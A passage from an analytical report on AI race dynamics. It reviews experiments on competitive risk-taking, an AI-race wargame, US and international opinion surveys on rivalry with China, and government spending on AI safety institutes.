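Players who had fallen behind were noticeably more likely to play Unsafe only after a round in which both players had been safe. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimates suggest more Unsafe play by the player in front, but these estimates are sums of coefficients, and the sums alone do not show whether they differ reliably from zero. Simpler regressions with one coefficient for all situations also give a small positive number, meaning slightly more Unsafe play by the player in front.

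The paper's title therefore goes further than its data. "Drives" implies a cause, while the researchers describe their results as associations. In the title's favour, unsafe choices move a player ahead, so risk-takers tend to end up in front, which could hide a tendency for players to become more cautious when ahead. The coefficient did become more negative once the regression controlled for first-round choices, as one would expect if this were happening. Even so, a title about copying one's rival would have fitted the evidence better.

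Players who were behind may also have sometimes chosen Unsafe for a reason unrelated to fear of falling behind. Under the rules, losers never suffered a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the higher payoff for Unsafe at no risk. With a maximum risk of 90%, a player facing an opponent who always chose Unsafe could expect 16.6 units from playing Safe once and Unsafe from then on, staying half a step behind and losing. Choosing Unsafe every time would lead to a tie and an expected payoff of only 6.8 units.

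In the experiment, a setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas in most of the models described earlier, a disaster hurts everyone. If the risk had been shared, players might have been more reckless, or more careful if they disliked harming a stranger.

The players were 28 years old on average and competed for £2 against someone they knew nothing about. Officials and executives have far more to lose, and they answer to advisers, voters or shareholders. Because every player faced the same kind of rival under the same rules, the experiment cannot show whether competition itself made people act less safely, or whether a different reference group would have changed their choices.

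### Who tries hardest in a patent race

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tested the effect of position by giving some players head starts in two-player races for a patent. The experiment had 94 participants and 470 races. In each round a player could make no effort, a low effort worth one point or a high effort worth two, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8 units. If both players made some effort, each gained an extra point from the other's research. The first to reach 16 points won 20 units, and the loser still paid for their own effort.

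Some pairs started level. In others, one player had a head start of two or four points, and the players swapped roles in the next race against new opponents. Those who started ahead won about 95% of the time. Average effort was highest when the players were level in a round and lowest for players who were behind. In races that started far from the finish, effort averaged 1.65 for level players, 1.47 for leaders and 0.84 for followers. In races that started closer, the averages were 1.76, 1.54 and 0.96.

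Theory predicted that a player two or more points behind would give up immediately. Followers did not do so, but they clearly tried less hard. The differences in effort between positions mostly grew in the second half of the sessions, so players seem to have learned that chasing a leader was rarely worth the effort.

These players could not trade safety for speed, so their effort measures how hard they raced, not how recklessly. If developers behaved the same way, the pressure to hurry would be greatest between close rivals and would ease for a company that was clearly behind. A country that compared itself with a distant leader might then invest less in the race instead of cutting corners to catch up.

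An older experiment found a weaker effect of position. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Zizzo tested a patent race in which the results of investment depended partly on luck. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. Luck might explain the weaker effect, since a follower who might get lucky has more reason to keep investing. But Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, tested races that also involved uncertainty, with several prizes and no fixed end, and most versions still moved towards one entrenched leader.

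Kassab and Xie describe two other experiments that bear on AI policy. Aghion and colleagues (2018) increased competition between firms and found that firms level with their rivals invested more in research, while firms that were behind invested less. Silipo (2005) let players choose between cooperating on research and working alone. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. If AI developers did the same, agreements between close rivals would be easiest to reach early and would fail when the technology was most dangerous.

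### When a contest rewards risk

Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, studied contests in which two players chose between a safe and a risky strategy. They showed that risk-taking depends on the size of any lead and on correlation, meaning how far the two players' gambles tend to succeed or fail together. Their subjects mostly behaved as the theory predicted.

A simplified calculation shows why correlation matters. Suppose both strategies have the same average result, and the risky one's results follow a bell curve with variance *v*. A laggard wants the gap to vary widely because that is its only chance of overtaking, while the leader wants the gap to stay stable. If only the laggard gambles, the variance of the gap is *v*. If both gamble and the correlation between their results is *r*, the variance is 2*v*(1 − *r*). The leader therefore protects its lead by copying the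 laggard's gamble when *r* is above 0.5 and by playing safe when *r* is lower.

In AI, this suggests that a leader is more likely to copy a laggard's risk-taking when both use similar methods. If an untested training technique would help or harm both developers equally, the laggard cannot use it to overtake a leader that also adopts it. This reasoning leaves out the possibility of a disaster, which would give both developers a reason to hold back.

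Frequent updates on results may also encourage competitors to take risks. In many investment experiments, people take less risk the more often they learn how their investments are doing, apparently because they see more of the losses. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2014), in *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, found that people competing for a prize instead tend to take more risk the more often they see results. Monthly league tables of AI models could conceivably have a similar effect on developers, though the experiment did not involve investment in technology.

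Eriksen and Kvaløy (2017), in *No Guts, No Glory*, designed tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10% of players followed it in the first rounds. Most of those who played worse strategies took even more risk as the game went on. Risk-taking fell significantly when the researchers reduced the number of contestants or stopped showing players what the winners had done. An earlier version of the study, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), reports that a winner's choice in one round strongly affected how much risk competitors took in the next.

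This result fits the copying that Fernández Domingos and Han observed, and it comes from changing the game rather than searching the data afterwards. It also suggests that people copy the visible winner even when copying is a bad idea. A developer whose rival succeeds after a hasty release might make the same mistake, because it sees the success but not the risk the rival took.

### Playing out an AI race

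Wargames let people act as governments and companies over a whole race, but with less experimental control. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, report on 43 sessions they ran of the game Intelligence Rising between 2020 and 2024. Players usually form four teams, two for states and two for technology companies. Each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions and decides how to use its research capacity, including whether to put any toward safety. Teams can keep their moves secret. A dice roll partly determines whether the most advanced AI turns out to be safe.

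When research was public, the company teams almost always began to race one another. They stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority in their own decisions. Deception was common. One team, playing Microsoft, signed a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research was complete, then secretly carried on. Teams usually cooperated only when a government stepped in, for instance by nationalising a company or partnering with it.

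Intelligence Rising is also the only one of these exercises in which a team has rivals at home and abroad. American companies usually sided with the United States and Chinese companies with China, and the losing bloc often used force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that China was more likely to attack when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. So a race between American companies could lead to conflict with China, even though the companies were not mainly trying to beat China.

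These are the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game, and they had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They also decided the outcomes of many of the players' actions. They had built the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that this happened in most sessions. Many players came from groups already interested in AI risk, and five sessions took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI is widespread. The game is better evidence of how a race could unfold than of how likely it is to unfold that way.

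The most useful result for safety investment may be the gap between what company teams told governments and what they did. Players had no real investors or customers, yet they learned to talk about safety more than they invested in it. Researchers who rely on developers' public statements could easily miss the same behaviour in real companies.

### Changing the rival

None of these experiments varied who the rival was. Eriksen and Kvaløy came closest by varying the number of rivals and how much players saw of the winners. Intelligence Rising includes domestic and foreign rivals, but its designers did not compare sessions with and without a foreign rival.

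Researchers could test whether the choice of rival matters by slightly changing Fernández Domingos and Han's game. They could tell some players that their opponent came from a friendly country and others that the opponent came from a hostile one, while keeping the payoffs the same. If players chose Unsafe more often against the hostile opponent, that would suggest that enmity makes people less careful, as *Racing to the Precipice* assumes.

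A second version could keep the opponent the same and show players how their progress compared with that of either the fastest or the average player in earlier races. If Robert Powell is right that states worry about what a rival could do to them and not about rank itself, this comparison should make no difference, because the earlier players could not affect anyone's earnings in the current race. If players who saw the fastest racers chose Unsafe more often than those who saw the average, the choice of reference group would matter even without a threat.

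## What surveys show about rivals, leadership and safety

Far more Americans think China is ahead in AI than think the United States is. In a June survey of 3,488 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% considered the two about equal, and 33% were not sure. The best American model was slightly ahead of China's best in March, so by model quality, many Americans wrongly think their country is behind.

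Another poll reported that month found almost the reverse. Public First, a London consultancy, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Wilkins reports in *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI* that 51% of the American respondents thought the United States was leading, 24% chose China and 25% did not know.

Part of the difference probably comes from the answer options. Public First's three American figures add up to 100%, so it apparently gave people no way to call the race a tie. But even if everyone who told Pew the countries were equal had picked the United States, along with the extra 8% who were unsure in Pew's survey, the American share would rise only from 12% to 38%, still 13 points short of Public First's 51%. The rest of the difference must come from something else, such as the wording or the sample. Pew asked which country was "more advanced",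 while Public First asked about capability and innovation. Someone could think that China has the more advanced technology but that American companies lead the market.

In an older survey, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), 2,000 American adults rated AI research in either the United States or China against that of other industrialised countries in June 2018. About 46% rated American research above average or best in the world, and 52% said the same of China's. Opinion may have changed since then, but the near-tie could also come from the form of the question, because respondents did not have to choose between the two countries.

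Public First found more people naming China than the United States in 11 of the 14 countries it polled outside the United States, the exceptions being Japan, India and Vietnam. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes clear majorities for China in the 11, but the figures Wilkins gives for four of them are all below half. China led by 49% to 36% in Mexico, 44% to 26% in Britain, and 40% to 27% in both Canada and France. The poll did not cover China, according to the list of countries in GZERO Media (2026), so it cannot show whether Chinese people also favour their own country.

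### How much people care about leading

In Pew's survey, 43% of Americans said it was extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in developing AI. Another 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it mattered little or not at all.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) drew a stronger conclusion from a survey of 2,000 Americans that spring: the public appears to want winning the race to be a top national priority. On a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), 37% gave American leadership a 10, and 72% gave it at least a 6. But a high rating doesn't show that people put leadership ahead of other goals, because they can also give schools, hospitals and AI safety a 10. The two surveys' findings are also closer than their headlines suggest, since 77% of Pew's respondents considered leadership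 at least somewhat important.

RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader, and 38% answered 10. People who called themselves more familiar with AI placed more value on American leadership, after RAND controlled for sex, education and age, but they were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that many people value leadership because of what the technology offers, while their worry about China comes from their view of China in general.

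If RAND is right, some support for leadership is about absolute position. People who want better medicines and higher wages from AI would want them whichever country came second. But the worry about China might shrink if the likely winner were Canada. This is a guess, because RAND did not ask about any other country.

Thinking that China is ahead in AI does not seem to be the reason people want the US to lead. Republicans and those who lean towards the party are less likely than Democrats to tell Pew that China is ahead (30% against 43%), yet more likely to call leadership extremely or very important (54% against 34%). Men are also less likely than women to think China is ahead (31% against 41%), but more likely to attach great importance to leading (50% against 36%). These groups differ in many other respects, and Pew did not test whether individuals who think China is ahead care more about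 leading. Even so, convincing more voters that China is ahead might not make them much keener to race.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found that adults who knew more about current AI capabilities were more likely to support stronger regulation. It used a knowledge score, while RAND asked people to rate their own knowledge, so the two surveys may have counted different people as knowledgeable. Still, the results suggest that enthusiasm for leadership and support for regulation can rise together.

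Specialists have been less concerned about the rivalry than the public. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence (2021)* compared machine-learning researchers with the American adults in Zhang and Dafoe's survey. The researchers rated the importance of reducing risks from US–China competition at 1.77 out of 3, well below the other AI problems on their list, while the public rated it at 2.52. The question was about technology companies and governments managing these risks, and the paper suggests that some researchers took the risks seriously but doubted that those institutions could manage them. The results predate ChatGPT.

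### What an arms-race message changes

Zhang and Dafoe's survey included an experiment on how people respond to messages about an arms race. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed one was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions of dollars on AI for uses such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and propaganda. One group read nothing more. The others read a short news article with one of three messages:

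- **Stay ahead.** A senior National Security Council official argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- **Danger.** The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- **Common humanity.** The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

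People then gave their opinion of two policies. The first was to invest more in military AI so that the United States "doesn't fall behind China's" capabilities, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was to work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if the United States had to give up some advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), so knowing whether someone supported military investment barely helped predict whether they also wanted cooperation.

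The call to stay ahead of China had little effect. The danger message reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, according to the chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* in the Center for the Governance of AI's report. The report's summary calls this a slight decrease. Both descriptions could be accurate if the 27% refers to average agreement on a scale. Agreement was weak to begin with, so a small shift would be a large percentage of it.

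The effect may also be due to chance. The common humanity message carried the same warning about war and had no clear effect. Testing three messages on two policies gave six chances to find an effect. If no message worked and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level would be about one in four.

Every group first read that a race was beginning, so the experiment cannot show the effect of race framing itself. The call to stay ahead may have failed because the introduction had already made everyone think of a race. A better test would give one group a neutral description of American and Chinese AI research. It could also ask about testing models for longer, since military spending is a poor stand-in for safety investment.

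*Beyond Killer Robots (2026)* surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI that varied in how lethal they were and how much control humans kept. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. Perhaps people who consider AI dangerous do not want an enemy to be the only one with it. A campaign that stressed the dangers of AI could therefore increase support for racing, but this correlation does not show that it would.

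### Safety rules or the lead

Several surveys have asked people to choose between AI safety and something they might have to give up for it. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports two surveys by Change Research, the polling firm where Swartz works. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a Gallup survey run with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the academics Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested preferences in seven countries.

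| Survey | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swartz, April 2026, 2,702 registered US voters | Stricter AI rules, even if the United States might cede its lead to China | Majority for stricter rules |
| Swartz, March 2025, 2,299 registered US voters | Stricter rules at home, even if American companies became less competitive globally | Majority for stricter rules |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025, US adults | Keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% for keeping rules |
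| AI Policy Institute, June 2026, 1,007 likely US voters | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards |
| Lundgren and Tallberg, December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries | Regulation to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI" | Safety ahead by 12 percentage points |

Change Research's April question is the most relevant to the choice of rival because it names China. Swartz reports that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even with this trade-off. But he paraphrases the question and gives only the word "majority", which could mean 51% or 75%, so his report can't show how much support the rules lost when voters had to consider China.

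The trade-off may also have felt like less of a sacrifice than it sounds. Only 12% of adults in Pew's survey thought the United States was ahead of China, and a voter who believes China already leads loses nothing by agreeing to give up the lead. Pollsters could test this by first asking who is ahead, then comparing the answers of people who think the United States leads with those of everyone else.

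Voters do care about China, however. In Change Research's 2025 survey, most supported both keeping the American lead and slowing China's AI development. When they had to choose, most still preferred stricter rules to making companies more competitive.

*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants to protect artists' work from AI. More people supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. The poll only compares how popular these ideas are, so we cannot tell from it which one people would give up if they had to choose.

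The reason a question gives for caution can also affect the answer. In earlier AI Policy Institute polling that TIME reported before the 2024 election, 82% of Americans preferred to slow AI development to account for the risk of a catastrophic accident, while 8% wanted to speed it up. People who have just thought about catastrophe will probably favor slowing down more than people who have just thought about new medicines.

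Lundgren and Tallberg did more to balance the two sides. They introduced each set of questions with the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, then asked people to choose between pairs of proposed regulations. The proposals varied at random in their purpose, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers separate the effect of each feature.

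The 12-point gap means that people chose about 56% of the proposals that favoured safety and 44% of those that favoured innovation. But both proposals in a pair had the same purpose about 43% of the time, so purpose could not affect those choices. In the remaining pairs, people must have chosen safety over innovation by roughly 60% to 40% to produce that gap. This is a clear preference, but a much narrower one than Gallup's 80% to 9%.

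The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and more modest in India. In China the estimate was in the same direction but was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.072). Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries favoured international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that these differences partly reflect each country's competitive position. The study included only two leading AI powers, so other explanations are hard to rule out.

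They also found that highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. Officials and executives mostly belong to this group, so general polls may overstate how much the people who make safety decisions would sacrifice for safety. The proposals did not mention a rival, and wanting innovation is different from wanting to beat another country.

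### Opinion inside China

Chinese respondents are often optimistic about AI and also support regulating it. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, China's two most prestigious. Of these students, 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, and 85.3% wanted the government to regulate it.

The students were more divided about slowing down. About 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 43% opposed it. In American polls from 2023 that Corvino and Li cite, between 51% and 61% supported a similar pause. They also cite a Chinese survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a research organisation in Beijing, in which 27.4% favoured pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. In the same survey, about 91% supported a mandatory ethics and safety framework for every large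 model used in social services. Many people who don't want development to stop seem to support mandatory safety rules.

Most of the students (60.7%) disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 25.7% agreed. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, so this result is more convincing than the one on regulation, where agreeing meant supporting regulation.

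On both questions, though, the popular answer matched the Chinese government's position. The students answered anonymously but had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, and Corvino and Li warn that fear of the authorities may have affected the answers. The students may also differ from other Chinese people, although many will probably go on to influential jobs. They were not asked whether they saw the United States as a rival to beat, so the survey does not show whether race framing is mainly Western, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh believes.

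### When the rival gains too

Studies of trade come closer to testing how people feel about another country's gains. *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (Mutz and Kim, 2021) varied whether Americans, people in a partner country or both would gain or lose from a trade policy. Americans chose policies that were best for other Americans over those with the largest total gains.

This choice alone does not show a concern for relative gains. Suppose one policy gives Americans 10 and their partner 20, and another gives Americans 12 and the partner 6. Anyone who cares only about how much Americans get will choose the second. In Joseph Grieco's formula, that person's *k*, the weight on the gap between the two sides' gains, is 0.

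A clearer test compares the first policy with a second that gives Americans 8 and the partner 2. Both sides are worse off under the second policy, but Americans are ahead. Someone with a *k* of 0 would still choose the first policy, but someone with a *k* of 0.5 would value it at 5 and the second at 11, and so would accept 2 less for Americans to put them ahead.

Yeung and Quek (2022) found some evidence of this kind of concern in an experiment during the US-China trade war. When both sides stood to gain, the relative size of their gains affected people's opinion of the trade policy. If people thought the same way about AI, they might oppose paying for safety research that also protected a rival.

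But people's views on trade may be a poor guide to their views on AI safety. A trade deal divides jobs and income, so one country can do well while another does badly. Preventing a global AI disaster protects both countries, and people may not see a rival's survival as their own loss. Delaying a model is more like trade, because a rival could use the time to win customers.

Mutz and Kim varied who gained but not whom people compared themselves with. A pollster could test the choice of rival directly by asking Change Research's question and randomly naming China, Britain or no country. If support for stricter rules fell only when the question named China, the choice of rival would affect voters' views on safety.

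### From opinion to budgets

Even strong public support for safety may have little effect on spending. The polls above mostly cover rules, speed and leadership. Someone can support mandatory testing without wanting to pay for a larger AI safety institute, particularly if they expect developers to pay for the testing.

Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 2,010 people, found that only 9% of Australians had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. A government could probably cut the institute's budget without most voters noticing.

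Distrust of government could be another obstacle. Stanford HAI reports that 41% of Americans think federal AI regulation will not go far enough, while 27% think it will go too far. But only 31% trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed and below the average of 54%. People who want more regulation may hesitate to give more money to a regulator they don't trust.

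Zhang and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that public opinion had not shaped much of the discussion about AI, but they expected its influence to grow, as it had on immigration and trade. Recent American policy shows little sign of that influence. President Trump cancelled Biden's safety reporting requirement in January 2025, and two months later Change Research found a majority in favour of stricter rules. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach fits public preferences, including those of Americans, less well than any other major power's approach. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argues in *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians* that AI safety laws are lagging behind public opinion.

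Politicians could pay more attention to AI safety if voters cared more about it. Voters put much more pressure on a government by changing their vote over safety than by agreeing with a pollster about it. GZERO Media reports that just over a third of people in the 15 countries Public First surveyed ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of rivalries between countries.

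Politicians can also influence public opinion. Trump has declared that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and Republicans are 20 points more likely than Democrats to consider leading in AI highly important. Some Republicans may have adopted his view, while others may have already held it and supported him partly for that reason. Pew surveyed people at only one point in time, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations. But if officials help create the opinion they later cite, a poll showing support for winning the race is weak evidence that voters pushed them into it.

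Developers might respond more to customers than to polls, but customers do not always act on the worries they report. RAND notes that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025, months before Americans told RAND how much they feared Chinese leadership. According to The Next Web, most of the people in Public First's poll who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway. A developer that saw the same pattern in its own sales would have little commercial reason to delay a model for the sake of public trust.

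## What governments have spent on AI safety

The American AI safety institute gets $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). American companies nevertheless build far more of the most advanced AI than British companies do. American officials describe AI as a race with China, so the gap in spending is what one would expect if race framing made governments spend less on safety. But the budgets don't show why the governments chose these amounts, and several other explanations also fit.

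### What each government spends

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the clearest budget. The British science ministry planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). That was a 9% cut followed by a freeze, while the ministry expected its total research budget to grow faster than inflation. A year later, the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gave no period for the money, but if spread evenly over the three years to 2029/30, it would raise the yearly budget to £100 million.

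The American figure is a ceiling. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill* reports that Congress directed "up to" $10 million to the institute for fiscal 2026, but "no less than" $55 million to AI research and measurement at its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Figures for other countries are much less reliable. *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, an unsigned online directory, gives budgets for the Canadian and Singaporean institutes and a staff count for the Japanese one. AISI lists more than 100 technical staff.

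Wider AI spending includes £1.6 billion over four years from UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. It also includes more than $5 billion that about 15 American agencies have committed to the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

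| Government | Safety institute's yearly budget | Staff | Wider AI spending | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £60m, before the extra £120m | Over 100 technical | About £400m a year through UKRI | About 13% |
| United States | Up to $10m | – | Over $5bn for the Genesis Mission, period unclear | About 0.2%, very rough |
| EU | – | – | – | – |
| Canada | C$10m (C$50m over five years) | – | – | – |
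| Japan | – | About 23 | – | – |
| South Korea | – | – | 9.4 trillion won, its record AI budget | – |
| Singapore | S$10m | – | – | – |
| India | – | – | – | – |
| China | – | – | – | – |

The British share is £60 million out of £460 million, or about 13%. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the institute's £240 million over four years came out of £2 billion for the government's AI plan, which gives a similar share of 12%.

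The American share depends heavily on what counts as AI spending. The administration's 2027 defence request included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Safety funding of $10 million is 0.02% of that request, which Congress may not grant, and about 2% of the $468 million that Senate appropriators proposed for Genesis work in the Department of Energy. Counting all of NIST's $55 million as safety money would make each share roughly five times larger.

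Some of the $5 billion for Genesis may be relabeled money from existing research budgets. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the White House's senior science adviser expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027.

Britain's safety share also depends on what is counted as safety. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) breaks down an autumn package of more than £700 million for AI, of which over £415 million went to "AI security". The safety institute's £120 million is about 17% of the package. The "AI security" total, about 59% of the package, also includes £165 million for defence against biological threats and £130 million for cyber defence, much of which uses AI to protect people from other dangers.

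The institutes also do different jobs, so two with equal budgets could be spending them on quite different things. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* lists the British institute's work as testing models before and after release, doing basic safety research and organising international summits. Singapore's institute began in 2022 as a centre for digital trust.

### Does a two-country race lower the share?

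On these figures, the government that sees itself in a two-country race spends a much smaller share on safety. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) puts Britain among the "middle powers", which prefer international rules and cannot match the ambitions of the United States and China. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) argues that the race metaphor harms such countries because it makes their AI policy look like a choice between two sides.

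But this compares only two countries, and any two countries will differ. Complete figures for all nine governments would be of limited help. If only the United States counted as racing, the chance of it having the lowest share by luck would be one in nine. If China counted too, the chance of the two having the lowest shares by luck would be one in 36, because there are 36 ways to pick two governments out of nine. That result would meet the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it wouldn't show that the race was the cause.

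Country size could produce the same pattern. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put most institutes' budgets at around $10 million a year in October 2024, according to the personal website veda.ng. An institute needs testers and computers however much its government spends on AI, and $10 million would be 10% of a $100 million AI budget but 0.2% of a $5 billion one. The United States and China probably run the largest AI programmes, so they could well spend the smallest shares on safety even if nobody in either country mentioned a race.

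Public spending figures also leave out safety work that governments require of others. The EU AI Office's powers to inspect and fine developers took effect on 2 August 2026. If a developer spends €50 million on tests to satisfy the office, none of it appears in a public budget. A government that relied on regulation could therefore devote a tiny share of its spending to safety and still cause a lot of safety work.

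None of the models, experiments and surveys described earlier estimates how a government's perceived standing affects its safety spending. A convincing study would have to follow many governments' budgets for several years and record how far behind officials believed their country was before they set each budget. It would also have to distinguish new funding from existing funding that had been relabeled.

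### What changed after DeepSeek

DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 is the closest thing to a natural test, because it suddenly made Chinese developers look much less far behind American ones. A week later, President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. At the Paris AI summit in February, Vice President Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said there that the race was far from over and disputed that Europe was too late.

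All three governments were already worried about their position before R1 came out. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned the EU in an official report that it was falling behind in advanced technology. The British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which aimed to speed up the building and use of AI, a week before R1's release. President Biden called for American leadership in his farewell address two days later.

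| | Before the release | After it |
|---|---|---|
| British institute's budget | About £50m a year | £66m in 2025/26, then £60m a year planned |
| British institute's name | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute, from February 2025 |
| American institute's budget | $10m | Up to $10m in fiscal 2026 |
| American institute's name | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, from June 2025 |
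| EU AI Office | No power yet to fine developers of general-purpose models | Inspection powers and fines from August 2026 |

Britain's AI safety budget rose at first. The American one stayed at the $10 million that OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus* (2024) reported in June, though inflation has since reduced what it buys. OMFIF described that sum as a total package, so the yearly budget may have grown. If fear of falling behind had led governments to cut safety spending, these budgets should have fallen.

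Names and mandates changed more than funding did. The OECD (2026) describes the British institute's new mandate as broader, covering both safety and security, while *AI Safety Institute Landscape* describes it as narrower because the institute dropped its work on bias and free speech. SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* reports that the institute's first research fund after the change, worth £5 million, covered misuse of AI and human oversight of autonomous systems. This suggests that the institute kept its interest in the most serious dangers.

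In the United States, dropping "safety" from the institute's name looks more like a change of purpose. The blog post *AISI international comparison*, from hey.paris, argues that the administration removed the word because it implied constraints on industry, and that the institute now mainly helps AI systems reach the market faster. The post's account of motives is opinion, but the new name does replace "safety" with "innovation".

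The American institute changed its name again in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change probably means little, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI and the National Science Foundation has adopted it too (NSF, *Super Intelligence*).

The institute's worst problems came more than a year after DeepSeek, and a budget that stayed at $10 million would not reflect them. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. By August the institute had stopped publishing its test reports, and Congress was asking why. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press that politicians might suppress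 or soften the institute's findings, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it more money.

### The change of president and plans already made

The Republican Party's July 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, six months before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 cannot have prompted that promise. Trump took office on the day of the release, which makes the effects of the two events almost impossible to separate by timing. R1 may have helped his officials defend the repeal, and perhaps made them bolder about what followed.

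European decisions were also under way before R1's release. Britain had already published its plan for faster AI growth. The EU had set the date for the AI Office's new powers in a 2024 law, and it let them take effect even after its leaders had seen China catch up. France created a safety institute on 31 January 2025, 11 days after the release, so it had almost certainly started planning the institute earlier.

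CERRE names the Draghi report, Trump's return and DeepSeek's success as reasons why the EU, the United States and China changed their positions, but does not estimate how much each contributed. The best evidence against a large DeepSeek effect is that governments reacted differently to the same event. Britain had set aside £240 million for its institute within five months, while the United States kept its institute's budget flat and removed "safety" from the institute's name. If governments automatically cared less about safety when China was less far behind, Britain and France should have moved the same way as the United States.

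There could still be an effect in the United States alone. American officials regard China as their main rival, so news about China should matter more to them than to British officials. Testing this would require knowing what the Trump administration would have done if DeepSeek had released R1 a year later.

### Governments that copied each other

Comparison with other countries can also lead governments to do more about safety. Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and set up what the OECD calls the world's first government-backed AI safety body. The OECD says this body was the model for institutes in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore.

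Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* dates the American institute's launch to the same month as the British one's, so the Americans may have been keeping pace with Britain as much as copying it. Japan, Canada and the EU followed, and South Korea and Singapore introduced their institutes around the Seoul summit in May 2024. These governments were comparing themselves with one another on safety, and perhaps none wanted to arrive at a summit with nothing to announce, which would explain why so many announcements fell close to summits.

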